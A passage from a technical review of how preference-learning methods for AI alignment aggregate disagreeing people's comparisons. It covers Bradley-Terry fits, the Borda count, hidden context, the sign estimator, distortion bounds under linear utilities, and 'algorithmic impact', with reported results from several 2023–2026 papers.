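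The researchers counted these errors on the same rankings they used to fit the weights. Four statements on each of 500 topics give only 1,500 independent differences, about two for each weight, so memorisation may account for much of the method's apparent accuracy. They also stopped the Bradley-Terry fit after at most 100 steps and capped its weights at 1, which may have worsened its results.

The advantage shrank to about 2 to 9 percentage points when they compressed the descriptions to between 25 and 500 features, using 100 or 500 topics. In five of those eight settings, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method did.

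The slack is informative when compared with its limit, the total needed if all weights are zero. With a margin of 0.00001, that limit is up to 0.02 for the 500 topics. The smallest slack was 0.0021 with all 768 features, about a tenth of the limit, and 0.0126 with 150 features, or 63%. The full descriptions can therefore express nearly all of these groups' preferences, while the compressed ones can express much less of them, though adding features would reduce the slack even if the preferences were random.

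### What a pooled fit recovers

If people disagree, a model fitted to their pooled comparisons has to compromise between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this compromise for a model that can give each option any score. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering. With unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. In the example with four cottages, S wins 2/3 of its comparisons, P 5/9, Q 4/9 and R 1/3, so this fit ranks S first, as the majority does.

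The Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the model learns to leave that information out. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing it and 20% gain 10, including it would raise average utility by 1.2 points, but an answer that includes it would win only 20% of comparisons.

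Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which option has the higher average utility, so, as in Whitfill and Slocum's result, no method can solve this in general. The Borda count does give the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, since catering to whoever feels most strongly may be dangerous.

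Researchers can at least detect hidden context by training a model to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their model, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when it was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data, and only 53% on both together. A standard reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. With another version of their model, scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

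### People with strong preferences

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study the same problem when everyone's utility is linear and the aim is to recover the average of their weights. If the differences between options are normally distributed, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit points in the direction of

$$\mathbb E_\beta\big[\,v(\beta)\,\beta\,\big],\qquad v(\beta)=\mathbb E_X\big[p(1-p)\big],$$

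where $\beta$ is a person's weights, $X$ is the difference between two options, and $p$ is the probability that this person picks the first. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for someone who is unsure and close to zero for someone who is certain, so the fit gives less weight to people with strong preferences.

The influence of very confident people levels off, although Aouad and colleagues say that it vanishes in the limit. A person's influence depends on $v(\beta)$ times the size of $\beta$, and $v(\beta)$ shrinks in proportion as $\beta$ grows. If a person's utility differences have a standard deviation of 1, their influence on the fit is about 0.21. It is 0.39 for a standard deviation of 10 and 0.40 for 100. Beyond a certain point, having stronger preferences adds almost no influence, much as in a vote.

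In their simplest example, 70% of people value option A 1 point more than option B, and 30% value it $M$ points less. The first group picks A 73% of the time, so A gets at least 51% of all answers however large $M$ is. The pooled fit therefore ranks A higher, although B has the higher average utility once $M$ exceeds 2.3.

Their remedy is to choose the utility function that orders the most pooled answers correctly, which is the same as maximising concordance. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, more than half of the answers on any pair favour the option with the higher average utility, so the method recovers the right order. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees.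 But in the example with the 70% and 30% groups, where utilities aren't symmetric, the remedy also picks the wrong option, because that option still gets more than half of the answers.

### Welfare lost by using rankings

Economists call the total utility people get from a choice its welfare. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible welfare to the welfare of the rule's choice. Suppose cottage P offers the sea and cottage Q offers a garden. Two people put weights of 0.51 on the sea and 0.49 on the garden, and a third puts a weight of 1 on the garden. The majority picks P, which gives a welfare of 1.02, but Q would give 1.98, so the distortion of majority rule is at least 1.94.

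If we assume only that each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, worst-case guarantees weaken as the number of options grows. They are therefore useless for a language model, which can give an enormous number of answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that with linear utilities, the worst case has a limit that depends only on the number of features $d$. The paper assumes that each person's weights and each option's features are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the options are varied enough for every person's weights to be a mixture of the options' feature vectors.

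Their rule finds the best option on each feature, then has people vote for their favourite of these finalists. Every person puts a weight of at least $1/d$ on some feature, and the best option on that feature scores at least $1/d$ on it, so each person's favourite finalist gives them a utility of at least $1/d^2$. There are at most $d$ finalists, so the winner is the favourite of at least $1/d$ of the people. The average utility is therefore at least $1/d^3$, and since it cannot exceed 1, the distortion is at most $d^3$.

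No rule that uses only rankings and picks a single winner can guarantee a distortion that grows more slowly than $d^2$. A rule that picks at random, with suitable probabilities, can reduce this to a multiple of $\sqrt d$. These worst-case guarantees are very weak when there are hundreds of features. In tests on film ratings and a survey of opinions about abortion, the worst distortion consistent with people's rankings fell as the number of features rose, even though the theoretical limits rise.

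### The impact of a fitted model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), describes a fitted model by its effect on people instead of by its weights. The model makes many choices between pairs of options. If $\alpha$ is the difference in features between two options, a model with weights $\theta$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\alpha\cdot\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its impact is

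$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\alpha\left(\sigma(\alpha\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right],$$

an average over the choices that it will face. A person with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi$ compared with deciding every choice by coin flip. Everyone's welfare is therefore linear in the impact, even though it is not linear in the model's weights. A designer can set a minimum for each person's welfare and then find the impact with the highest total by linear programming.

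If a pooled Bradley-Terry model chooses at random with its fitted probabilities and faces the same mix of questions as in training, its impact is the same as that of copying a randomly chosen labeller's answer to each question. This is because the fit sets the weights so that, averaged over the questions, $\alpha$ times the model's probability of choosing the first option equals $\alpha$ times the share of people who picked it, and the impact depends on the model's choices only through that average. In the example with cottages P and Q, if people answer without mistakes, the fitted model picks P two-thirds of the time, for an expected total of 1.34. A system that always picks the option with the higher score would choose P every time and get 1.02.

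Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested whether their conclusions depend on utilities being linear in the original features. They fitted each person's choices with and without the square of every feature, and measured accuracy on held-out answers. The data cover choices between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between victims of self-driving car accidents (the Moral Machine), and between answers from language models.

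| Data | Answers per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | Welfare lost by assuming linearity | Welfare lost by copying a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% | 15.7% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| Language model answers | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% | 26.0% |

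Adding squares of features clearly helped only in the comparisons of kidney patients, where people had answered hundreds of questions. It improved the predictions for 56 of 77 people there, but for only 3 of 19 in the food donation comparisons and 1 of 200 in the Moral Machine. Adding products of features didn't help in the Moral Machine either. For comparisons of language model answers, the squares raised accuracy but made the predicted probabilities worse.

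Some of the kidney questions were repeated. On these, the linear model predicted 89.9% of answers correctly, and the model with squared terms predicted 92.5%. Wojtowicz and colleagues put the noise ceiling for these questions at 93.1%, because people's answers were inconsistent 6.9% of the time. If 6.9% is how often two answers to the same question disagreed, the ceiling could be as high as 96.4%, which would leave more room for a better model.

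The last two columns suggest that how one combines people's preferences matters more than whether each person's utility is exactly linear. The welfare lost by assuming linearity is the loss from deploying a model built on linear utilities when the true utilities include the squared terms, so it leaves out any other kind of curvature. The last column shows how far total welfare falls below its maximum when a randomly chosen person decides.

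Both columns also add up utilities across people, using the size of each person's fitted weights as a measure of how much they care. In a Bradley-Terry model, that size depends on how consistently a person answers. Someone with mild preferences who answers carefully therefore counts for more than someone with strong preferences who rushes.
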